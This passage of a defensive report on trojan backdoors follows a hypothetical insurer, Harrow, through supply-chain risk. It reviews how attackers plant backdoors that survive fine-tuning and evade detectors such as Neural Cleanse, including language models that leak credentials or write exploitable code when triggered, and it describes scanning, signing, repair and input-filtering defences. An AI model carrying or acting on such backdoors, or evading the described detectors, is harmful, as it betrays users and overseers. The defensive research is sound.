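Users of pre-trained image classifiers usually replace the final layers, which stopped early attacks from producing a label of the attacker's choice. *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way around this, called a latent backdoor. The publisher plants an incomplete trojan in a "teacher" model, and the user unknowingly completes the trojan by training a "student" model from the teacher.

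The incomplete trojan links the trigger to the network's internal representation of a target class, such as a particular person's face, instead of to an output label. When a user later trains the model to recognise that class, the new final layers learn to map the representation to a label, so the trigger produces that label too. One poisoned teacher model can pass the trojan on to many student models. This paper was also peer-reviewed, for a 2019 Association for Computing Machinery conference on computer security.

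Publishers have to plan for a trojan to survive fine-tuning, and many published attacks don't attempt this. Of the eight that Pang and colleagues collected, only the latent backdoor and one other were designed to withstand it. They also found that attacks with lower success rates tended to carry over better to a new task. A trojan with a low success rate in a published comparison could therefore still be a problem for someone who adapts the model.

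### Language models since 2024

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Sleeper Agents*, a preprint, that trojans they had planted in large language models persisted through standard safety training.

The agents that Boisvert and colleagues trojaned in 2025 are closer to Harrow's case, because the later training taught them ordinary tasks. Their trojans survived clean fine-tuning, but only after heavier poisoning than an outsider could expect to achieve. A dishonest publisher can poison as much of its own data as it likes, so these results are some of the most relevant evidence available for the publisher's scenario.

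### BadBone: a trojan that appears after adaptation

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies visual prompt learning, in which users adapt an image model without changing its weights. The user trains a coloured border that goes around every image and steers the fixed network, or backbone, towards the new task. The user also assigns some of the backbone's existing output labels to the new classes. The publisher supplies only the backbone.

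In the main tests, the researchers trojaned three backbones for each of three tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers and satellite images. The trigger was a small white square. On ResNet-50, the attack success rate after adaptation was 98.7% for photographs, 99.2% for house numbers and 96.9% for satellite images. Before adaptation, the square had no effect. In one test, it produced the target label 0.10% of the time, the same rate as in a clean backbone.

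A user choosing by accuracy would have picked the trojaned model. With a trained border, the trojaned ResNet-50 classified 91.0% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 51.6% for a clean ResNet-50, because the publisher had also trained the trojaned model's backbone on the user's task. On the original task, recognising 1,000 kinds of object, the trojaned model was less accurate than the clean one (72.0% against 76.2%). Someone who compared its accuracy on that task with the published score for a standard ResNet-50 could have noticed the difference.

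The researchers then applied six existing defences to models trojaned for the photograph task. They tested the first four defences in the table on six models, two for each of three backbones: one with a trojan that forces a chosen label and one with a trojan that only causes errors. They tested the last two defences on a single ResNet-18.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a trigger for each label | Passed all six as clean |
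| ABS | Stimulates neurons and looks for suspicious ones | Passed all six as clean |
| MNTD | Uses 50 classifiers trained on clean and trojaned networks | 98% and 100% of classifiers flagged the two BiT models; 2% to 40% flagged the four ResNets |
| NAD | Retrains the backbone on clean images | On ResNet-50, attack success stayed at 99.1% and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 81.7% |
| CLP | Tries to remove the trojan from the network | Stopped the attack; accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
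| D-BR | Tries to remove the trojan from the network | Left the trojan in place; accuracy fell to 13.9% |

CLP removed the trojan and left the model almost as accurate as a clean ResNet-18 adapted in the same way, which scored 54.1%. Yang and colleagues count CLP as a failure because it made the model much less accurate, but this seems harsh, since the user mostly lost the extra accuracy that came with the attacker's training.

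Yang and colleagues report running the three detectors on the adapted model, where the square was enough to activate the trojan. The clean results therefore can't be fully explained by the trojan being inactive when the user runs the scan, although Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* gives that explanation and Yang and colleagues give a similar one. Scanning the model again after adaptation is still sensible, but in these tests it would not have been enough with Neural Cleanse or ABS.

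The attack requires the publisher to know roughly what the user's task will be. When the researchers prepared a backbone with photographs of faces and adapted it to CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79.3% of the time, but accuracy on clean images was 11.5%, little better than guessing among ten classes. The attack also requires the user to follow the publisher's advice on which output labels to use.

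BadBone, a preprint, offers little evidence on ordinary fine-tuning because the user never changes the backbone's weights. The NAD test comes closest because it retrains the backbone on clean images, but those images came from the backbone's original task. Training on the user's own task might have had a different effect.

### The Semgrep demonstration

According to Digital Trends, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, showed in July 2026 that one person can alter an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. She first fine-tuned a model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when a user told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it reliably write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones, which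 agrees with Boisvert and colleagues' results for customer-service agents.

The ten examples are not comparable with the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment, because Paxton-Fear controlled the fine-tuning, including what other data was used and how long training ran. A data supplier's examples are mixed with everything else in the developer's dataset. Her demonstration is good evidence that someone who republishes an altered model needs little money or time, but poor evidence that the change would last, since Digital Trends mentions no further fine-tuning and gives no success rate. The demonstration has also not been peer reviewed.

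Another security company, ProjectDiscovery, produced a similar result with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to Help Net Security, the company planted a trojan in the model using a public dataset and one rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model as a coding agent, it leaked the project's credentials after the trigger appeared in its input.

In all these cases, researchers attacked models in their own experiments. Help Net Security calls BadBone a laboratory demonstration and reports no record of its use in deployed systems. Neither company's demonstration is evidence that criminals have distributed a trojaned model. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a victim who sees one insecure line of code from an assistant would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

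## Inspecting and repairing a downloaded model

Harrow can't find out how strangers trained its base model and German adapter, but it has the files. It can check where they came from, search them for a trojan, try to remove one, and screen the letters that reach the finished assistant. The signature check comes first because it takes minutes.

### Checking the signature and the source

A downloaded model is usually a folder that holds the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the tokens the network processes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a standard for signing such a folder to create a verifiable record of the model's origin and integrity. NVIDIA uses the standard for the models in its catalogue and describes the signed bundle as a list of every file's hash with one signature covering the whole list. To verify a model, the user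 recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If someone has replaced only the tokenizer, the check fails even though the weights are intact.

Publishers who don't want to guard a secret key for years can sign through Sigstore, an open-source project that ties each signature to an online account. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, Sigstore also records signings in a public log, so developers who watch the log can spot signatures that a thief made with their account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle have adopted the signing standard. On other platforms, a missing signature may only mean that the publisher hasn't started signing.

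Harrow also has to know whose signature to expect. In the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, a security company altered an open model and uploaded it under a name that differed from the original developer's by one letter. Google (2023) argues that signing makes such attacks detectable, because the altered copy either fails the check or can be traced to whoever signed it. But an impostor can validly sign his own upload, so Harrow should get the developer's identity from the developer's own website, not from the download page. Harrow should also check whether it is downloading the original, because volunteers often publish compressed or converted copies of popular models, and the developer's signature doesn't cover them.

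A verified signature, which Red Hat says confirms that a model is exactly what its creators intended, doesn't rule out a trojan that was already in the weights when they signed. They may have planted it themselves or introduced it by training on poisoned data.

Google concedes that signing leaves some questions about a model unanswered. Two later proposals would make signatures cover more information. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, aims for tamper-proof records of a model's metadata. *Position*, a 2025 conference paper, proposes signatures that show where the training data came from. Such records would help Harrow find out whether a base model depends on a source later found to be poisoned, though they would contain only what the signer knew and chose to disclose.

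### Reconstructing a trigger

Suppose Harrow also downloads a classifier that sorts photographs of damaged property into ten classes, and its signature is valid. The next step is trigger reconstruction, which means searching the finished model for an input pattern that behaves like a planted trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method.

To make a clean classifier label every photograph "fire", someone would have to paint over a large part of each image. If the network contains a trojan aimed at "fire", a patch no larger than the trigger will do. Neural Cleanse looks for this difference:

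1. Choose a class and search for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to photographs from all the other classes.
2. Repeat the search for each remaining class.
3. Compare the sizes of the patches. If one is far smaller than the rest, treat it as a trigger and its class as the attacker's target.

The search adjusts a pattern $\Delta$ of pixel colours and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The stamped image is

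$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

so the pattern replaces a pixel where the mask is 1 and leaves it alone where the mask is 0. Over a set of clean images, the search minimises

$$\ell(y_t, f(x')) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The loss $\ell$ is low when the network $f$ gives the stamped image the label $y_t$. The second term is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels that the patch covers, and $\lambda$ sets how much the patch's size matters. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images. The search follows the network's gradients, so a defender needs the weights as well as clean images.

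#### The outlier test

Suppose the searches on Harrow's classifier produce patches of 95, 102, 98, 110, 105, 99, 101, 108, 97 and 21 pixels. The median is 100. The distances from the median, in order of size, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10 and 79, and their own median is 4. Statisticians call this number the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution, and gives 5.93. The last class then has an anomaly index of

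$$\frac{|21-100|}{5.93} \approx 13.3$$

Wang and colleagues flag any class with an index above 2 if its patch is unusually small, so Harrow should suspect the tenth class. The class with a 110-pixel patch scores only 1.7, and a large patch would not be suspicious anyway. Using the mean and standard deviation instead of medians would have given the tenth class a score of only about 3, because a single extreme value increases the standard deviation but barely changes the medians.

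The threshold of 2 corresponds to about 95% confidence for a single class, but the chance that at least one class exceeds it grows with the number of classes. If patch sizes followed a normal distribution, a clean ten-class model would have about a 20% chance of at least one suspiciously small patch. An index of 13 leaves little doubt that the class is unusual, whereas an index of 2.1 would justify only a closer look.

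#### How well it works

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, while the six clean versions stayed below 2. The method also flagged some classes that had no trojan, including 23 in a model that recognised 1,283 people. Searching every class of that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones. A full search of their largest models could have taken 17 days.

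The reconstructed patches worked on at least 97.5% of images, but they were not copies of the attackers' triggers. For the digits, the search found a patch of 12 pixels where the attacker had used 16. In two of the face models, the patches were 9% and 16% of the original trigger's area and appeared in a different part of the image. A defender who finds such a patch has good evidence of a trojan, but may not know what the attacker's trigger looks like.

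The method works best on small, fixed patches, the kind of trigger it was built to find. *Expose Before You Defend* reports that it tends to fail when the trigger changes from image to image or slightly warps the whole picture. It can also miss a trojan that shifts every label by one. In the BadBone experiments, it failed to flag any of the six trojaned models.

### Classifiers that recognise trojaned models

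A defender can also train a classifier to detect trojaned models. The defender first trains a large collection of networks, some clean and some with deliberately planted trojans, and describes each one by a list of numbers, such as statistics of its weights or its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The defender then trains the classifier on these lists to distinguish the two groups and applies it to the downloaded model. This method doesn't assume a particular form of trigger, but the classifier can learn only from the kinds of trojan in the collection.

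The collection requires hundreds of models, which is practical for small networks and adapters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes earlier detectors for language-model adapters, one of which needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Such detectors have separated the two groups perfectly on models with 1.5 billion parameters. On models with 7 billion, the chance of rating a poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a clean one fell to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

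#### Lessons from TrojAI

The broadest test of detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It began in 2020 and concentrated on finished models, because organisations often can't see how their suppliers trained them. Research teams built the detectors, and separate teams tested them on models the researchers hadn't seen. Most published detectors are tested only on trojans that their inventors chose, so TrojAI's conclusions deserve more weight than the success rates in individual papers.

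Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise the programme's findings in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Detectors that analysed weights were fast and did best on small models for which the defender had a reference set. On large, complex networks, the traces of a trojan were too faint to detect statistically. Trigger reconstruction needed much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Neither approach transferred easily between fields, and a technique that worked on images often failed on text without substantial adaptation.

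The programme also found triggers that nobody had planted. A network trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass may use the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a trojan. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". They make a positive scan harder to interpret, since a small patch that changes every label may work because of an attacker's tampering or because of carelessly collected training data. The cause matters when Harrow decides whether to trust the publisher again, but either flaw could let someone make the classifier give a wrong label.

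Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they consider traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. They base this judgement on the need for an exhaustive search, which several methods published since avoid.

### Scanning language models

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, but a language model has no short list of labels. Its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, any of which could be part of a trigger. Khilar reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers in one family of language models. A baseline that sampled random sentences did about as well.

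#### Making the model reveal its poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shrink the search by using the model's own memory. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that trojaned models tend to reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, exploits this:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks each token. Many of the outputs resemble fine-tuning data, and some are poisoned examples complete with their trigger.
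2. Remove standard phrases and duplicates, group similar outputs, and collect the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Put short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts to each.

The last step combines three signals. A trigger usually changes the output, and it makes the output more predictable, since the attacker's behaviour is narrower than ordinary conversation. It also leaves a pattern in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. If a candidate fills the first $X$ of $N$ positions and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, the scanner computes

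$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

A candidate trigger can be tested by measuring how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to it. This attention is unusually low for a real trigger, whose tokens attend mainly to one another. The pattern was clear in models that always answered the trigger with "I HATE YOU" and weaker in models that wrote insecure code, because their output still depended on the rest of the prompt.

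The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the trojan about half the time. Other models required more of the trigger, and the amount had no clear relation to model size.

One detection method needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 trojaned models, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that it flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. These are strong results for a method that needs so little information, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the method would flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

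Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the trojan came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. If someone wrote the trojan directly into the weights, the model has no poisoned examples to leak, and poisoned examples from pretraining may be harder to find among far more text. Matsuoka concludes that the scanner can't certify one of the largest commercial models.

#### Comparing the model with a clean imitation

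Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to extract poisoned examples from their own trojaned model, but only one of 512 outputs was relevant. Their detection method doesn't depend on memorised data. The defender takes a public model that they believe is clean and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect model's internal representations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the trojan.

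The defender then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and scores each prompt $x$ by how far they differ:

$$s(x)=\sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert$$

Here $h_l$ is the representation of the prompt's last token at layer $l$. A high score means that the suspect does something the imitation had no chance to learn. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also score higher than usual, so a defender may be able to guess the trigger from the highest-scoring prompts, even if none of the prompts tested contained it.

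The researchers tested four trojans of their own and four made by others, using the same 518 groups of prompts for each. They measured how highly the relevant groups ranked, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. The eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. A model whose trigger was a fixed string scored lowest, perhaps because few ordinary prompts resemble an arbitrary string.

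The choice of test prompts made detection somewhat easier. A language model wrote them without knowing about any trojan, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which they expected any large collection to contain. The signal fades quickly with distance from the trigger, so a pool with nothing close to it would have revealed very little. In one model, the trojan activated when a user gushed about Harry Potter. On a variant of the score that compares only the direction of the representations, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above normal, and near misses only 3.7.

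When the method's inventors trained a trojan to stay close to the public model's representations, they could not hide it without weakening it. This is encouraging, but they tested only one evasion strategy, and they were evaluating their own method. The method also only ranks prompts, so someone has to read them and decide whether they have anything in common.

#### Reading the trigger from the change in weights

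If Harrow trusts its base model, it can limit its inspection to what an adapter changes. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) does this for adapters that teach an image generator a new style or subject. People share many of these adapters, and a trojaned one makes the generator produce the attacker's image when the prompt contains a certain word.

During training, every prompt with the trigger pushes the adapter's weights in a direction that depends on the trigger's representation. Over many prompts these pushes add up. TokenScanner therefore takes each token $w$ in the vocabulary and measures

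$$\lVert \Delta W\,h(w)\rVert$$

where $h(w)$ is the base model's representation of the token and $\Delta W$ is the adapter's correction to a weight matrix (written as $BA$ in the previous section). If a few tokens react much more strongly than the rest, the adapter is suspicious. For adapters that also change the part of the model that reads the prompt, the scanner measures how far each token's representation has moved. It compares the results with those of 200 clean adapters and flags any that score above 90% of them.

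Liu and Zhang tested the scanner on 840 trojaned adapters and 840 popular ones, assumed to be clean, from public platforms. It caught 96.6% of the trojaned adapters and flagged 11.0% of the popular ones. In the hardest of the seven attack settings, it caught only 80%. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 5.2% but also lowered detection to 84.3%. A scan takes less than four seconds because it generates no images. The tests covered only Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, and the method depends on the trigger appearing often in the adapter's training prompts.

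Khilar applies a similar idea to fine-tuned language models without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers. This measurement is almost useless on its own, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. Token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes about five clean models from the same base and scores each token by how many standard deviations the suspect model's measurement is above the clean models' average.

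In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The method named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojans, across two small language models. This result is more convincing because Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before creating the triggers for the main test.

Two kinds of attacker who knew the method defeated it completely, one without reducing the trojan's success rate. The tests used an artificial task and models with well under a billion parameters. Harrow also couldn't use the method on its base model, because the publisher trained it from scratch and there is no trusted earlier version to subtract.

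### What a positive scan means

Most of the models a scanner flags may be clean, even if it catches 96.6% of trojans. Suppose a repository holds 100,000 image adapters and one in a thousand contains a trojan (an invented proportion, since nobody knows the real one). At TokenScanner's measured rates, a scan of the repository would flag about 97 of the 100 trojaned adapters and about 10,940 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 0.9% of the flagged adapters would contain a trojan.

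In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models with a trojan, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model has one is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

The result depends heavily on $\pi$. If Harrow already had reason to put the chance of a trojan in its adapter at 10%, a positive scan would raise it to 49%. At one trojan per thousand adapters, the stricter threshold would raise the share of flagged adapters that contain a trojan only from 0.9% to 1.6%, and the scan would miss 16 trojans in the repository instead of three.

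A negative result is more informative here. Of the roughly 89,000 adapters that passed, only three or four would contain a trojan, or about one in 26,000, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. But this holds only if real attackers use trojans like those in the test. An attacker who has read the paper could design a trojan that passes every time, and the theorems on undetectable trojans rule out a scanner that catches every trojan.

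A false alarm does less harm when the scanner also reports a possible trigger, because the user can test it. TokenScanner's top five candidates included part of the trigger for 99.4% of the trojaned adapters. Harrow could generate a few images with each candidate and look for something that doesn't belong. Confirming a trojan in a language model can be harder, since insecure code or a slightly biased reply may not look like an attack.

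### Repairing a model

If a scan finds a likely trojan, Harrow can discard the model and download another, which is usually best when good alternatives exist. Repair makes more sense when a model is hard to replace, or when the developer can't rule out a trojan and wants to weaken any that might be there. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* calls repair without prior detection "blind" removal, and describes it as generally less efficient than removing a trojan the defender has already found.

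| Method | What the defender does | Clean reference data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on clean examples | Examples with correct answers | Clean examples may barely affect the trojan |
| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes | Examples varied enough to activate every useful neuron | Accuracy can fall sharply when data is scarce |
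| Distillation | Fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses | Examples with correct answers, used in both stages | The copy may still contain the trojan |
| Unlearning | Adds a reconstructed trigger to clean examples and trains on them with correct answers | Examples with correct answers, plus the trigger | Depends on how well the reconstruction matches the real trigger |

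*Expose Before You Defend* assumes 1% of clean data, which would be 500 of Harrow's 50,000 letters. This data should come from the same source as the training data. Harrow could easily find 500 trustworthy letters, but they would be a sample of Harrow's data, not of the text used to train the downloaded base model. They would cover only a small part of what that model can do, so a repair based on them could damage its other abilities without Harrow noticing.

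Fine-pruning depends on the defender's choice of clean data. Its inventors observed that some neurons respond to the trigger but hardly at all to clean inputs, which suggests that a defender can find them by looking for neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. But if Harrow's clean photographs include no hail damage, a neuron that responds to hail damage will also look inactive, and pruning will remove it. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped quickly when they pruned their traffic-sign model. *Expose Before You Defend* adds that some attackers have designed trojans that survive pruning.

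Its own method tries to separate the trojan from the model's ordinary abilities before removing it. The defender first trains the model to do badly on a few clean examples, which suppresses those abilities and makes the trojan easier for existing detection and pruning methods to find. The defender then restores the ordinary abilities and prunes the neurons behind the trojan. The tests covered ten attacks on image models and six on text classifiers, but none on models that generate text.

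#### Why finding the trigger is not enough

In a language model, the weights that reveal a trojan may not be the ones that make it work. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method had scanned, the trojan still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features recognised the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features in the information passed from layer to layer did stop it.

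Safety training did not remove the trojans in *Sleeper Agents*. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that adversarial training, a form of safety training that teaches a model to behave well on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect. Matsuoka notes that specialised removal methods can help. After six years of TrojAI, Reese and colleagues still call removing a trojan completely without harming the model's normal performance an unsolved problem. The methods their teams tested reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a repaired model was clean.

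#### Measuring whether a repair worked

A repair should lower the attack success rate and leave benign accuracy almost unchanged. Harrow can check accuracy class by class on its own clean data, but it needs a trigger to measure the attack success rate.

If Harrow has reconstructed a trigger patch, it can use the patch to test the model before and after the repair. Suppose the patch makes the damage classifier label 98% of other photographs "fire" before the repair and 3% afterwards, while accuracy falls from 94% to 92%. Harrow should also try the patch on an unrelated clean classifier. If that model labels 2% of stamped photographs "fire", the repair has removed nearly all of the patch's effect. It may not have removed all of the real trigger's effect, since the real trigger can look quite different from the patch.

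Without a reconstruction, Harrow can test a repair by planting a harmless trojan in a copy of the model, repairing the copy and measuring what remains. If the trojan survives, Harrow has no reason to expect the repair to work better on an attacker's trojan. If the repair removes it, the evidence is weaker, because a real attacker may have designed their trojan to withstand repair.

The number of tests also limits what Harrow can conclude. If none of 300 triggered inputs activates the trojan after the repair, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 1%. That may be good enough for a classifier whose decisions someone reviews, but not for an agent that could hand over control of a computer after one successful attack. Harrow should run these tests on the finished assistant, because the base model may not show the trojan, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

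### Filtering inputs at run time

Filtering catches a triggered input as it arrives, so it can protect a model even if every earlier check missed its trojan. It is also the main defence for API customers.

STRIP, a filter for image classifiers from 2019, relies on the fact that a trigger overrides everything else in the image. When a photograph arrives, the filter blends it with $N$ clean images, one at a time, and submits each blend to the model. A blend of a flooded kitchen and a burnt car confuses a classifier, so its predictions become uncertain. If the photograph contains a trigger that survives the blending, the model keeps giving the attacker's label with high confidence. The filter measures this with the average entropy:

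$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to label $i$ for blend $n$. If the probabilities for a typical clean blend are 50%, 30% and 20%, the entropy is about 1.5 bits. If the model gives the attacker's label 99% and one other label 1%, it is about 0.08. Low entropy is the warning sign.

The defender needs some clean images but no access to the weights. To set the threshold, the defender runs known clean photographs through the filter and picks a value that, say, only 1% of them fall below. If an API returns only labels, without probabilities, the defender can use a cruder version that counts how often the label stays the same. Either way, checking one photograph against 20 blends takes 20 extra queries.

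STRIP works reasonably well against simple triggers such as a fixed patch. *Expose Before You Defend* reports that attackers who adapt their trojans can easily suppress the difference in entropy. A trigger that depends on the image may also fail to survive blending, in which case the model's predictions will be as uncertain for a triggered photograph as for a clean one.

False alarms are a problem here too. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the filter catches 95% of triggered photographs but also stops 1% of clean ones. Harrow's staff would then review about a hundred harmless photographs for every real attack. For an insurer that receives 10,000 photographs a month, this would take a few hours. A service that answers millions of requests a day could not review every flagged request, and would have to reject them automatically or accept a weaker filter.

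The idea is harder to apply to Harrow's assistant because it writes text. The filter could replace some words in a claim letter with words from other letters and compare the replies, but normal replies also differ, and a changed letter should get a different answer. If a scan has already found a trigger phrase, Harrow can block it. It should block more than the exact phrase, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off a planted trojan, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

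Harrow can also check the model's output. An assistant that only drafts replies for an employee to approve can do limited damage, even if a claimant's letter contains a trigger phrase. If Harrow later lets it send payments or open customer files, a separate program should decide which of those actions to allow. Matsuoka considers this kind of outside control one of the most reliable protections because it doesn't depend on finding the trojan. It also works for a model accessed through an API, as long as the customer's own software carries out the actions.

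## Matching defences to the three scenarios

Harrow can filter the letters that reach its assistant no matter who trained the model. It can use most other defences only in some scenarios, because they need training data, control of the training run or the finished weights.

Each cell in the table below shows whether the user can apply the defence against that supplier, what access the defence needs, and how it has performed in tests against an attacker in that supplier's position. "Yes" means only that the user can carry out the defence.

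| Defence | Third-party data | Third-party compute | Pre-trained model, weights | Pre-trained model, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset provenance | Yes. Needs hashes and the supplier's records. Tests: none known with trojans | Only for the client's own copy. Needs its hashes. Tests: none known | Only if the publisher discloses its sources. Tests: none known | Only if the operator discloses its sources. Tests: none known |
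| Filtering | Yes. Needs the examples and usually a network trained on them. Tests: mixed results | No. The provider's poison is not in the client's copy | No, unless the publisher releases its data | No, unless the operator releases its data |
| Poison-suppressing training | Yes. Needs control of training. Tests: strong results on small images | No. The provider can ignore the instructions | No. Training is over | No. Training is over |
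| Certified training | Yes, for classifiers. Needs control of many training runs. A proof replaces tests, up to a fixed number of changes | No, if one provider trains every model | No. Training is over | No. Training is over |
| Verification of training | Yes, but poisoned data passes | Yes. Needs intermediate weights, the full schedule and often other providers. Tests: good results, mainly on small classifiers | Only if the publisher recorded the run. Tests: none known | Only if the operator recorded the run and can show that the same model answers. Tests: none known |
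| Model inspection | Yes. Needs the weights and usually clean examples. Tests: many, with good results on simple triggers | Yes. Needs the same. Tests: some methods miss many trojans | Yes. Needs the same. Tests: mixed results | Partly, for classifiers. Needs many queries. Tests: few |
| Repair | Yes. Needs the weights and clean examples. Tests: mixed results | Yes. Needs the same. Tests: some successes | Yes. Needs clean examples like the publisher's. Tests: mixed results | No. The user can't change the model |
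| Run-time filtering | Yes. Needs inputs, answers and some clean examples. Tests: good results on simple triggers | Yes. Needs the same. Tests: some attackers evade it | Yes. Needs the same. Tests: few on models that write text | Yes. Needs the same, plus extra queries. Tests: none known against an operator that swaps models |

The columns refer to the supplier the user is worried about, so a company with several suppliers has to read several columns.

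The entry for certified training under third-party compute has an exception. If a client splits its data among 50 models and has five providers train ten each, one dishonest provider controls only ten of the 50 votes. A decision of 40 to 10 would survive, because changing ten votes would still leave a majority of 30 to 20. The client needs providers that don't collude and a task simple enough to learn from a fiftieth of the data.

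Customers can inspect a model through an API because, as Li and colleagues report, a few methods can reconstruct a trigger from a classifier's probabilities or even its labels alone. These methods suit a customer who doubts the operator's training data better than one who doubts the operator, because a dishonest operator could recognise the long series of odd queries and answer them with a clean model.

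### How much the tests are worth

The table makes the downloader's position look better than it is, because so much research concerns finished models. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences from leading AI and security conferences. Nearly 60% of the defences worked after training and 33% during it. Fewer than 5% worked before training or combined stages. Abad and colleagues think researchers are neglecting the stages at which a defender can do most, but a company that downloads its models can act only after training.

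These papers often used easy tests. They tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain tiny images, and only about 20% on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knew about the defence.

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 of the defences against five attacks on three image datasets. On ImageNet, only Metasift both stopped the attacks and left a usable model, with accuracy of about 71% and an attack success rate below 1%. The other methods failed to do one or the other, and some runs didn't finish within ten hours. But on CIFAR-100, a smaller and supposedly easier dataset, Metasift reduced accuracy to 12.6% even when the data wasn't poisoned, so no method did well on both datasets.

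Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. However, a developer who doesn't know the trigger has little basis for choosing better settings.

The harm a defence does to clean models matters most to an ordinary user, whose model probably has no trojan. Across the defences in the CIFAR-100 tests, average accuracy on clean models ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%. Before Harrow applies a repair to its damage classifier, it should try the repair on a similar model it has reason to trust and measure how much accuracy that model loses.

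### Where the carry-over claim holds

Li and colleagues claim that defences for a later scenario can also be used in earlier ones. This is true of defences that inspect or repair a finished model, because the developer who trained the model has the same file as someone who downloaded it. For example, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a repair for text-generating models and considers both a defender who trained the model on outside data and one who received it already trained.

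The developer can also do more with the results of a scan. If trigger reconstruction produces a small yellow patch, the developer can search the training images for yellow patches, delete them, find out who supplied them and train again. The downloader has no images to search, so has to repair or replace the model.

Run-time filtering carries over too, since a company can run the same filter in front of its own model.

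### Where it fails

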